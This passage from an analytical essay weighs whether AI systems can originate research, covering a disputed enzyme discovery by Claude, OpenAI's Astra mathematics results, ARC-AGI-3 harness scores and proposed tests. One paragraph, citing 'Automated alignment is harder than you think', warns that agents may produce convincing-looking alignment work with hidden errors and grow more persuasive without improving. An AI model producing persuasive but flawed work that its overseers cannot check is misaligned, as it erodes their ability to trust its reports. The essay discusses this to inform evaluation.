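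Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his unpublished research described essentially the same thing. According to the Russian news site The Insider, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same experimental data that Claude found. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

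Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the training data. If Anthropic is right, an agent independently chose something a specialist had also thought worth years of study, but if Mestre's suspicion is right, the agent may have recognised a finding a person had already made. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, so it's too early to say how fruitful the choice was.

OpenAI's mathematical releases provide little evidence that present systems can originate research ideas, because OpenAI supplied the problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz discussed ten results that the company had announced in August. He noted that once people knew which problems AI could solve, they got other models to solve some of them too. He thought the main barrier was often asking the right question.

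### New concepts

There is even less evidence that AI systems can invent concepts that change a field. One promising case is an Erdős problem that an AI system solved earlier in 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that people used related techniques to solve other important problems within days. Connecting two fields in this way is original, but both fields already existed.

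The zeta proof is harder to judge. Leech and colleagues note that it includes a new sieve, a tool for counting how many numbers lack certain factors. But the manuscript presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. At least four other manuscripts in the release cite the result, and mathematicians outside OpenAI have begun to build on it. This shows that the theorem is useful, but not that it gives people a new way to think.

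It may also take time to recognise a new concept in a proof that is hard to read. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. If the proof does contain an important new idea, work like Lei and Ren's rewriting could reveal it.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how an unfamiliar situation behaves, an ability that original research seems to need. Each task is a small interactive game without instructions, so the player has to try different moves to learn what they do and how to win. The designers try to make games unlike anything in the training data, so the test bears on Benson-Tilsen's question of whether AI systems can handle truly novel tasks.

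The ARC Prize Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the day it launched. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages the record of what has happened so far. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's context, the material it can consider at one time. In a long game, a model can lose track of an earlier discovery and have to make it again. Better management of the record probably prevented much of this.

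The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies, while the higher one shows what Astra can do with software built for it. Both are far above the best score in March. But each game is a problem someone else has set, with a definite way to win, so learning the rules of an unfamiliar game quickly doesn't show that a system could invent a game worth playing.

### Two readings of the record

On one reading, originality is rising along with other abilities. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment proposed sensible hypotheses, and the highest mark either paper received was for originality, at 3 out of 4. The agents failed because of poor judgement and a lack of persistence, both of which may improve with better training. In trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off, they reviewed the literature less thoroughly and wrote much worse. Opus 4.8 was well behind the best systems of late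 2026. If this reading is right, choosing problems and inventing concepts are simply harder than solving problems that have already been posed, and AI will learn to do them later.

Another interpretation is that AI systems succeed by recombining known ideas in fields where a program can check the answer. Mathematicians told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. People were also making progress on some of the problems in the later releases. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread. Agents also did poorly when researchers gave them questions whose answers could not be checked automatically.

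The fact that AI systems recombine existing ideas is weaker evidence against their originality than it seems, because much original human research does the same. The transformer, for example, was an existing design with a part removed. If AI systems can recombine ideas well enough, they might find the next advance of that kind.

The argument about checking is stronger, because developers can train a system to write better proofs by rewarding those that Lean accepts, but they have no similar test for whether a question is worth asking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that many tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise, so both people and agents may miss errors in work that looks convincing. More training could then make the agents more persuasive without improving their research.

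Researchers can test a new AI method by training a network and measuring its error, but a small test may badly underestimate a good idea, as it would have with the transformer. An agent that drops an ambitious hypothesis after one small experiment, as the NeurIPS agents did, could easily discard such an idea.

For now, the second reading fits the evidence better, because in every clear success either people supplied the question or a program could check the answer. The enzyme discovery could become an exception if Anthropic's account is accurate and the system turns out to be important.

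### A result that would tell them apart

A larger version of the NeurIPS experiment could help decide between the readings. Researchers could repeat it with 20 unpublished papers and each new generation of models, using graders who don't know which papers AI wrote, and run the Erdős test on the same models. If originality rises with other abilities, the models should improve on both. If AI mainly recombines ideas in checkable fields, scores on the Erdős problems should keep rising while nearly all the research papers still fail. Twenty rejections would be much more informative than two, because if each paper had a 30% chance of acceptance, all 20 would be rejected less than once in a thousand trials.

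eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* responded to the August results by proposing to choose a set of open problems in advance and count every failure. Tests of whether AI systems can originate research ideas should follow the same rule, because a company that can run thousands of attempts and publish only the best will always have something impressive to show.

Even this would mostly test how well AI systems pursue questions that people have chosen. The result would be decisive if a system chose its own question in a field where results can't be checked automatically, and introduced a concept that independent research groups then used. To guard against lucky hits, the organisers could fund 50 such projects by AI systems and 50 by human teams, conceal which were which, and count how many of the ideas other groups were using three years later. Immediate reviews couldn't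 replace the wait, because a reasonable reviewer in 2017 could have called the transformer a modest improvement in machine translation.
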